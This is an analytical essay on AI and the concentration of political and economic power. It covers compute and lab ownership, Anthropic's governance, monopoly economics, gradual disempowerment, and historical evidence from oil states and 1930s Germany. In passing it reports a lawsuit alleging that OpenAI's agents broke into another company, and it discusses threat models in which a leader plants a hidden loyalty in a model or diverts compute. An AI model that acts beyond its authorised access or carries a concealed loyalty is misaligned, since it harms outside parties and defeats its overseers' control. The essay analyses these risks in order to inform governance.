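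Davidson's 10% estimate on AXRP comes from a rough calculation. He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders will face few checks. He is less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as creating a hidden loyalty, or that it would work, and suggests about 40% for each. Multiplying these gives 16%, so the 10% estimate implies a roughly 60% chance that the other conditions hold. Davidson then wonders whether the total should be higher, since either a company or a government could make the attempt.

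He still thinks a power grab probably won't happen, because power is widely spread today, people can see the danger coming, and nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if someone else succeeded.

These guesses are hard to turn into a figure for the next ten years. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years would be about 3.5% per decade. But Davidson expects the danger to be greatest while governments and armies are first handing work over to AI, and to fall afterwards if that AI reliably protects the balance of power. The ten-year risk could therefore be well above or below 3.5%, depending on when the handover happens. He gave no number for the next five years, and said he would see no risk in that period without the possibility that automated AI research sets off an intelligence explosion.

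## How concentrated is control of the most capable AI today?

Three or four companies build the most capable AI models, and five own most of the world's AI computing power. In several of these companies, one person or a few people hold most of the voting power. A small group could use AI to seize power more easily if nobody else had systems as good, but no group is in that position now. The companies compete, and voters and governments can still make decisions the companies dislike.

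### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. The data leave out some owners, so the true share may differ.

The supply of chips has been even more concentrated. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes Nvidia as having had a near-monopoly, which Google's chips now challenge. Nvidia also depends on its four or five largest customers for about half of its data-centre revenue.

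The owner of a chip doesn't always decide how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A new rival with enough money could therefore still rent chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the rest of the world, so their shares are rising.

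Renting also makes developers depend on their suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

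Some suppliers also own shares in the AI companies they supply. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, and Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, TSMC and Google's parent company, Alphabet, put in another $26 billion when Anthropic went public. Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and competitor. Counting these companies separately may therefore overstate their independence.

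### Models, revenue and early access

Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI as the companies at the frontier. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of world output. Walmart's revenue is about 0.6%. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and if it kept growing at that rate each quarter, it would pass Walmart's in about a year and a half. But growth has already slowed sharply from the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled.

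Revenue also doesn't show who controls models that aren't yet on general sale. In spring 2026, Anthropic let about 50 partners use Mythos Preview. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026). So for a while, one company chose which 200 or so organisations could use the model. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

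Releasing AI agents to the public doesn't make access equal. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether people can use AI agents at all, how good their agents are and how many they can run. Suppose a tenants' association has one basic agent and the landlord has a thousand better ones. Both have access to AI, but the landlord can search every precedent, draft a reply to every complaint and negotiate with every tenant at once.

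The tenants could avoid depending on a provider by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. They would still need chips and engineers to run a thousand copies.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The filing describes in unusual detail who makes the decisions.

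The public could buy only Class A shares in Anthropic, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many exist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. A company whose members are seven co-founders holds that share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority can agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

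The founders also own Class A shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, these shares give each founder 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% for all seven. If the founders voted together, they would have about 61% of the vote, although they own only about a tenth of the company.

Giving away their wealth would barely reduce the founders' control of Anthropic. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic shares, but the Class F share would carry 50.1% of the vote even if they donated 98%. That share disappears only after the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

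The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors, so the founders don't choose most of the board. At first, the trust could elect one of five directors, and its share was due to rise to a majority over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust now has four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and one empty seat.

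NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. But it can remove the directors it elected and choose others, who would hold a board majority and could replace him. The trustees therefore have the final say over who runs Anthropic, while any four founders can decide almost everything else that shareholders vote on.

This arrangement gives Anthropic more freedom to put safety before profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the filing warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. But the same votes would protect the founders if they made a dangerous decision, and investors could do little except sell their shares.

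It is harder to judge how much protection the trust offers against an abuse of power. If a chief executive secretly diverted computing power or gave a model a hidden loyalty, the trustees would have to find out before they could act. At least three of the four trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. The trust's powers have no expiry date, but later amendments could change them. Before the filing, a supermajority of investors could have ended the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

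Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the industry. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying the concentration happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

### Who controls the other leading companies?

OpenAI also has a public mission and a separate body that controls it, a nonprofit foundation. The current structure dates from an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change it.

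Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has more than one class of shares. This gives Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, far more votes than their stake in the company alone would. Alphabet also has its own chips, data centres and profits, so Google DeepMind depends less on outside investors than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the investor service Webull. No foundation or trust chooses the company's board.

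xAI is part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Musk is entitled to about 42% of SpaceX's profits but has more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). By this measure he has the firmest grip of anyone leading one of these companies. Four Anthropic founders have to agree before they can use their majority, while Musk and Zuckerberg each need nobody's agreement.

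Such arrangements are also common outside AI. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The arrangements matter more at AI companies because of what those companies may soon be able to do.

### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. If C is the cost of production and Q is total output, this means that for any way of dividing Q between two firms:

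C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose training a leading model costs $10 billion, and answering all customers' requests for a year costs another $10 billion. One company can serve everyone for $20 billion. Two companies that each train a model and share the customers spend $30 billion in total. If they then undercut each other until the price of an answer only covers the cost of producing it, neither earns back the $10 billion it spent on training. A second company that expects this won't enter the market.

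*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) adds that one or a few firms already dominate parts of the AI supply chain.

Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor doesn't have to match the best model at release. Each further improvement takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a model slightly behind the best costs far less to train. Algorithms also keep getting more efficient. In the example, a follower might match the $10 billion model six months later for $1 billion, and the leader would have only those six months to charge a high price. Goldstein and Salib say this has happened repeatedly, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen releasing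 open-weight models about as good as the best models from six months earlier.

The 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of performance only partly supports them. It shows that a company can't keep charging high prices for last year's abilities, but it mostly measures what customers pay to use a model, not what a competitor pays to train one.

Anthropic's accounts also look more like those of a company in a competitive market than a monopolist's. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. This is weak evidence, though, because a company expecting to dominate the market later might also spend everything it earns on growth.

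Another dispute is whether user data could make an early leader impossible to catch, because more users would provide more data, which would improve the AI and attract more users. In the economic model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the industry tips towards monopoly once this effect is strong enough relative to how quickly the data lose value. According to the paper, training on human feedback and AI-generated data is likely to push the industry past that point.

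Goldstein and Salib think user data have become less important because developers now improve models largely by letting them practise in virtual environments, where software can check whether an answer is right. This argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, but less so for work such as giving advice or negotiating, where customers may be the only people who can tell whether the AI did well.

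Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, although any follower needs both. The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett (2026) is less worried about this part of the industry, because large platforms compete at every stage of production. That competition would help a new developer only if at least one platform had chips to spare.

Followers may not always publish their models, either. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as a business strategy that a developer can abandon. Meta published its Llama models through 2025 but did not release the weights of its 2026 model, Muse Spark. The supply of open models now depends heavily on Chinese developers. Users had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models alone by August 2026. US policy could slow those developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force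 since November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

So far, the evidence on models favours Goldstein and Salib. Several competitors are at the frontier, and more are not far behind. Competitors six months behind the leader can keep prices down, but they may not prevent a power grab if an intelligence explosion turns those months into a decisive lead. Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly and very thin profit margins, yet are "immensely powerful".

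### From market power to political power

Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the UN economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato, argues that companies with market power can gain the power to set rules. Once hospitals, banks and government offices rely on a few companies' AI, those companies' decisions about its design, price and availability start to work like public policy. Fortunato adds that large technology firms and populist politicians may both want weaker regulators and courts, though for different reasons. The essay plausibly explains how companies could gain influence but doesn't measure how much they have gained.

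The US government still has considerable power over the companies. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, and made an agreement with OpenAI. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate strategy. A government can credibly threaten to drop a supplier only if it has other capable ones.

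On August 27, however, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the court record cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). That makes the designation look less like a carefully planned competition policy. The ruling also restrained the government, but officials can still choose a supplier that accepts their terms, so one company's refusal offers limited protection while others are willing to take its place.

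The government has had less say over models before their release. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that in June, President Trump had still not issued an executive order that could require companies to share new models with regulators first.

Lawsuits can influence a company even when its shareholders can't. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, where Zuckerberg has most of the votes. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject, The Straits Times reports. AI companies now face similar pressure. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to its AI agents breaking into another company in July, according to the Los Angeles Times. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers over models that it says could cause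 catastrophic harm. It is too early to tell whether either case will change what the companies do.

Voters have been more decisive. On November 3, 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and Capital B reported only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution, not to the power of AI owners. A company that loses in one town can also try to build in another. Still, ordinary voters directly opposed some of the world's richest companies and nearly always won.

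Several companies compete in a concentrated market for the most capable AI, and control inside some of them is very concentrated. This falls well short of a small group controlling government policy, although evidence from local votes and a few court cases can't rule out strong influence over national laws. Extreme power concentration is further away still, because rivals, courts and voters can all restrain these companies. These restraints are weakest before a model's release, when only the developer and its chosen partners know what the model can do.

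## Do people keep political power when their work is not needed?

The voters who rejected data centres in November 2026 were also workers and taxpayers, and some were potential soldiers. Several writers argue that governments listen to such people partly because they need them. If AGI ended that need, people who lost their wages could lose their political power too, even if nobody staged a coup. The argument has three premises:

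1. Governments serve ordinary people partly because they need their taxes, their work and their military service.
2. AGI, combined with robots, would end that need.
3. Elections, courts and the other things that make governments serve people would not be enough on their own.

Without the last premise, the argument shows only that governments would have one reason fewer to serve their citizens, not that they would stop.

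### Three accounts of how it would happen

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in their April 2025 account of the "intelligence curse" that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can vote governments out or revolt. A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. If its taxes came from AI companies instead, it would gain more from building power stations and data centres. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer get any return from paying for them.

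Drago and Laine expect dependence on AI to be worse than dependence on oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs as well. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average country's revenue in 2022. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

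*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose political power even if nobody sought more of it. People influence governments and markets openly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also through how they do their jobs. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can apply a harsh rule leniently. Competition pushes companies, ministries and armies to replace these people with AI, because those that hold back fall behind. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Ministers and AI owners could also lose control.

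Carvalho is more concerned with what the rich would do once they no longer depended on other people. Feudal lords were harsh, but they needed stewards, blacksmiths and peasants. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars and spends the profits on food, cooks and gardeners, and the government taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converted the factory to build robots that cooked, cleaned and farmed its land, it would need neither employees nor customers, and the government would have no transactions to tax. The family would also have no material reason to support public schools or a basic income. This could happen even if many competing companies sold AI, so breaking up monopolies would not prevent it.

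Suppose a town closes its public school. In Drago and Laine's account, the government closes it because educated workers no longer raise revenue. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, an AI system drafts a budget that nobody fully understands, and the councillors approve it. In Carvalho's account, rich families teach their children at home with AI and stop supporting taxes for schools. Electing a different government might save the school if the old one saw too little reason to fund it, but would help less if the new councillors had to rely on the same AI system.

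### Would governments stop needing people?

The effect on taxes would depend on how far automation had gone. Suppose the government in the $100 economy taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%.

| Stage | Wages | Profits | Tax revenue | Part that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $50 | $22.50 | 67% |
| Labour share falls to 30% | $30 | $70 | $19.50 | 46% |
| Output doubles and labour share falls to 5% | $10 | $190 | $31.50 | 10% |

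At first the government has less money and still gets nearly half of it from workers. It becomes richer and largely independent of workers' taxes only when automation is almost complete and output has grown a great deal.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models something like the early stage for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income to capital, which governments tax less. If public services expand with demand, automating more of the public sector worsens government finances in all but two member states. The model assumes that everyone keeps a job, so the actual strain on government finances could be greater. For some years, then, governments might be too poor to look after their citizens well, which is a different problem from no longer needing them.

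AI income also differs from oil income in who receives it. An oil state often owns the oil, while most AI profits go to private companies, so a government has to tax them. Carvalho expects governments to strike a deal with AI companies that gives the companies a say in how the money is spent. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) describes how historians trace representative government in England and France to a similar deal, in which rulers needed taxes and the people who paid them demanded a voice in return. If AI companies paid most of the tax, they would be the ones able to make such demands.

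Workers could also lose the power to strike. In the country with 100 workers and 1,000 chips, a general strike would cut national income by half. With 99,000 chips, it would cut income by 1%. But this power might not decline steadily. If AI did everything except maintain the power grid, a few thousand electricians could stop the whole economy. Strikes would remain effective until AI and robots could replace the last essential workers.

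Replacing soldiers and police with robots could help a small group seize power suddenly, but it could also change politics more slowly. A lawfully elected government with robot police would have less to fear from protests, so it could ignore them more easily.

### Why elites shared power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a well-known theory of how ordinary people in Europe got the vote. As Carvalho summarises it, elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent riots, strikes and revolution.

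The theory also explains why elites gave people votes and not just money. Suppose workers can organise a dangerous revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps after a bad harvest. If the rulers offer higher pay that year, they have no reason to keep paying it in the other nine. Workers can foresee this, so they may revolt anyway. The vote makes the offer believable, because it lets workers set taxes in the quiet years too. The rulers agree to share the vote because they would rather pay taxes than lose everything in a revolution.

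If nobody could shut down the factories and robot police could disperse any crowd, an elite would never face a serious threat of revolt, so it would have no reason to extend the vote. But most adults in rich countries can already vote, so an elite would have to take the vote away or make it meaningless. A theory of why elites granted the vote doesn't show how easily they could withdraw it. Still, the vote may have survived partly because people could strike or revolt if anyone tried to abolish it, and AI could remove that protection.

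Carvalho also cites economists who emphasise competition within the elite. If rival elite groups extended the vote to gain allies against each other, voters were useful to politicians whether or not they could strike. Voters would stay useful after AGI as long as politicians had to win elections.

### What oil did to democracy

The best available test of the argument comes from governments that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states. The resource curse is the claim that such governments neglect and repress their citizens because they do not need their taxes.

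Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a scale from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and farm exports did not lower scores. Farming employs many more people for the same income, so the difference fits the idea that governments become less accountable when their money comes from something that needs few workers.

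Ross found less support for the idea that oil weakens democracy mainly through its effect on taxes. Governments that relied more on taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. He also counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people, so his results can't show whether democracy would suffer if a government replaced income tax with a tax on AI companies.

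Oil states differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure. One way round this is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison central to their 2011 study, which used data from 1800 to 2006 and found no evidence of a resource curse.

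Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, so the first century of data could show little about oil's effect. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms on the foreign companies that had kept most of the profits until then.

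This history suggests that a valuable resource does more damage to democracy when the government collects the income than when companies do. In the United States, AI profits now go mainly to companies. If the government took over the AI industry or came to rely on it for most of its revenue, it would look more like an oil state after 1980. The comparison is limited because AI companies could become politically powerful without the government's help.

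Some researchers dispute that oil became harmful to democracy after 1980. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several methods, groups of countries and measures of democracy, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income.

If oil weakens democracy, countries should become more democratic as their oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive.

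Something else around the time of each peak could have raised the scores, but they had not been rising beforehand, and the peaks were spread over several decades. The study is fairly good evidence that rulers become more accountable when they lose an income that doesn't depend on their citizens. It also suggests that the change is slow. Even after their peaks, the oil producers were much less democratic than countries without oil.

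### Why democracies with oil did better

Most of this evidence is about autocracies that failed to become democratic. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This doesn't show that a new source of income would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, examined this difference by comparing each of 12 countries that had an oil shock with a weighted average of previously similar countries that had not. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Ross's earlier estimates show a similar pattern. He estimated that a country of 20 million people that finds oil worth $10 billion a year would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point democracy scale if its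 average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He saw no discernible harm in Norway, Britain or the United States.

A likely reason is that new money strengthens whoever already controls the government. A dictator can spend it on loyal officers and favours. In a working democracy, journalists can find out where the money goes, courts can stop some abuses, and voters can choose a party that promises them a larger share. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had little corruption. Drago and Laine accept that its institutions protected it but doubt that many countries could build equally good ones in time.

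Oil may even have helped democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. This may be because a government with oil money can help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. AI would not have this advantage if the rich owned it, because the government would have to tax the rich to help the poor.

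This evidence is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but incomplete. Fuel exports were about 13% of Norway's GDP in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Norwegians still did most of the country's work, paid most of its taxes and served in its army. Their experience shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not what would happen if the government hardly needed its citizens.

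Oil states also differ greatly in how well they treat people who have little power. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor autocracies in the 1970s and later received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person each year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. These figures are hard to reconcile with *Position* (2026), a proposal for taxes on AI use, which describes most citizens of oil states such as Oman as living in "abject poverty".

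Oman's citizens received good healthcare without the power to choose their ruler. But if Eibl and Hertog are right that rulers provide for their people when they fear a revolt, Oman's example offers only limited reassurance, because a ruler with AI surveillance and robot police might not fear one.

### People who do not work still vote

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the argument that governments serve only the people they need. They do little paid work and few of them could serve in an army, yet democracies pay them large benefits that politicians are reluctant to cut.

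Pensioners have political influence without working, but this doesn't show that an entire population could. Most pensioners paid taxes for decades, and today's workers expect pensions of their own. Many workers would also have to support their parents if the government stopped doing so. A government that cut pensions would therefore anger people whose work it needs.

Mass job loss would also give the people who lose their jobs an advantage in elections. If AI did nearly all the work, almost every voter would gain from taxing AI owners, and very few would have to pay. People without work would be the overwhelming majority, so no party could win without them as long as elections decided the matter. Pensioners today, by contrast, need the consent of the many workers who pay for their pensions.

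Constitutions could help voters keep political power, because they give each citizen one vote regardless of income, and nobody needs a job to go to court. But constitutions depend on people to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could come to draft, interpret and apply laws too complex for citizens to understand without more AI. A country could prevent some of this by keeping human judges and election officials, but that would be less efficient, and they expect competition between countries to penalise inefficiency. This is a serious concern for armies, but a rich country would hardly lose its independence because its courts were slower.

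### Would generosity be cheap enough?

A very rich economy could support everyone at little cost to its owners. In the country with 99,000 chips, a tax of about 1% on the owners would double every worker's income. Even selfish owners might pay that to avoid trouble.

Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that did not. At this level of automation, the disadvantage would be small. Suppose owners in two countries invest all the income they keep, and the country without the tax grows by 18% a year. If a 1% tax reduces investment and growth in proportion, the country with the tax grows by about 17.8% a year, and after 50 years its economy is about 7% smaller than the other's. The disadvantage would be much larger earlier on, when AI produced less and the people who had lost their jobs needed a larger share of total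 output.

A government may neglect its people even when it can afford to help them, as in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money. AI owners could also find other uses for their wealth, such as competing with each other for land, status or military strength, and none of these has a natural limit.

Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people become richer through public payments or investments but lose influence over what the economy produces and what the government does. Someone living comfortably on an allowance might not mind losing that influence, but unless recipients could still vote for the allowance and enforce the result, it would last only as long as the people paying it wanted to continue.

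### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their account includes many feedback loops that worsen the slide and none that slow it. Jedlička expects people to organise long before the process is complete, because they respond to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has already done. The ballots on data centres offer some support for this, because voters opposed the industry before it had caused mass unemployment, though mostly for reasons other than unemployment.

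Jedlička does not claim that such opposition would succeed, but he expects conflict to make more outcomes possible, some of which could be worse. Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance could be difficult because companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them automate more. AI could also help governments stop protests. Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that this made further unrest less common.

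People who still have jobs can strike, and people who pay most of the taxes can make demands. They would therefore be much better able to secure a lasting share of AI income before full automation than after it. But the threat may not look urgent while wages are still rising, as they do in the early years of Korinek and Suh's simulations.

### The most doubtful premise

Reasonable evidence supports the claim that governments respond partly to people they need. Researchers still disagree about oil's effect on democracy, but the gains in democracy after declines in oil production are consistent with this claim. The evidence that taxes matter more than work or military service is weaker.

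Whether AGI would end the need for people depends largely on robots. If AI did only mental work, drivers, nurses and electricians could still strike, and soldiers could still refuse orders. Within ten years, a government might rely much less on office workers' taxes but still need millions of other people.

The most doubtful premise is that elections and courts could not protect people who had no economic power. This is plausible in an autocracy, where people have few other ways to influence their rulers. In an established democracy, nearly everyone would have a reason to defend the vote, and AI owners would have to give up only a small part of a very large income. These conditions make a gradual loss of power less likely than Drago and Laine suggest, but they might not hold if a small group also controlled the police and the army. No democracy has yet been able to do without its people's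 work.

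## Does mass unemployment endanger democracy?

A democracy could fail long before AI can do everybody's work. If enough people lose their jobs, or fear that they will, voters may elect a leader who promises to rescue them and then removes the checks on his power. He would not need AI to win, but he would take over whatever AI the government already had. The best-known case is Germany, where Dorrell notes that unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power.

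### Who voted for Hitler?

The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from just over 2% in 1928 to 38% in mid-1932, while unemployment in Germany rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. Yet most of the unemployed probably didn't vote for Hitler. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) combined census data with the results of six elections in 681 areas. They estimate that the unemployed were less likely than the average voter to support the Nazis. The unemployed turned to the Communists or, in Protestant areas, to the Social Democrats.

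The largest swing to the Nazis came from shopkeepers and other self-employed people, domestic workers, and people who helped in a family business. The Depression had cut their incomes, but they were unlikely to become unemployed. A party that mainly defended industrial workers had less to offer them.

The ballot was secret, so these results are inferences. If an area had 247 domestic workers and 635 Nazi votes, anywhere from none to all of the domestic workers could have voted Nazi. King and colleagues narrow the range by comparing many areas, but some of their estimates are hard to believe, such as Nazi support of over 90% in July 1932 among self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

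Unemployment could have damaged democracy even if the unemployed mostly rejected Hitler, because many of them chose another party that wanted to overthrow the system. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) reports that such parties had almost 60% of the vote by November 1932. The parties that supported democracy could therefore no longer form a majority.

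### Cuts made by decree

Heinrich Brüning, Germany's chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the slump by cutting spending and raising taxes. He hoped that visible suffering would persuade other countries to stop demanding reparations for the First World War. He made the cuts by emergency decree, and parliament let them stand without a formal debate.

In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues tested whether austerity helped Hitler. They used voting data from about 100 cities and 1,000 districts for the four elections between 1930 and 1933, and controlled for local unemployment and output. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote was a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. They found a similar effect when they compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar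 economies but different budgets.

Cuts to health and welfare spending had the strongest link with the Nazi vote. Death rates also rose more where health spending fell more, and accounting for deaths reduced the estimated effect of the cuts by about a third. Voters may therefore have been reacting partly to illness and death around them. After Brüning's last decree, Hitler published a pamphlet predicting that the decree would help his party win.

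The comparison between places can't show how many votes the Nazis would have won if Brüning had made no cuts. Historians still argue about whether he had an alternative, because Germany could not borrow abroad after 1930.

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, after the party had lost votes in the most recent election. By then, Germany had spent almost three years under chancellors who relied on decrees. Economic distress made the Nazis the largest party, but Hitler also needed a president willing to appoint him and a parliament that had already lost much of its role.

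### Why other democracies survived

The Depression was global, but most older democracies survived it. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. Voters had responded to the Depression by replacing President Herbert Hoover with another supporter of democracy, Franklin Roosevelt, who expanded relief. Extremist parties stayed small in Norway and Ireland. Fascist parties in Belgium and Denmark gained votes but did not win power.

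De Bromhead and colleagues studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. They found that a poor economy over three years or more raised the fascist vote, while one bad year had little reliable effect. After 1929, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points in countries that had been democracies before 1914, and by more than 8 points in countries that had lost the First World War, even leaving out Germany.

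They also estimate that Germany's slump by itself added 4.7 percentage points to the fascist vote share in their simplest model, and 7.8 in one that allows for the country's short history of democracy. The actual rise was about 40 points, or 19 if two older right-wing parties count as fascist throughout. Even if we take the larger estimate and the smaller rise, the slump explains less than half of the increase.

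This is encouraging for countries such as the United States and Britain, and it resembles the finding that oil did little harm to countries that were already highly democratic. But only a few countries were democracies before 1914, and many of them were also rich and had won the war, so it is hard to tell which advantage protected them. Citizens can also lose faith in an established system. Dorrell points out that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose during the eurozone crisis, although all three are still democracies.

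### Elections after financial crises

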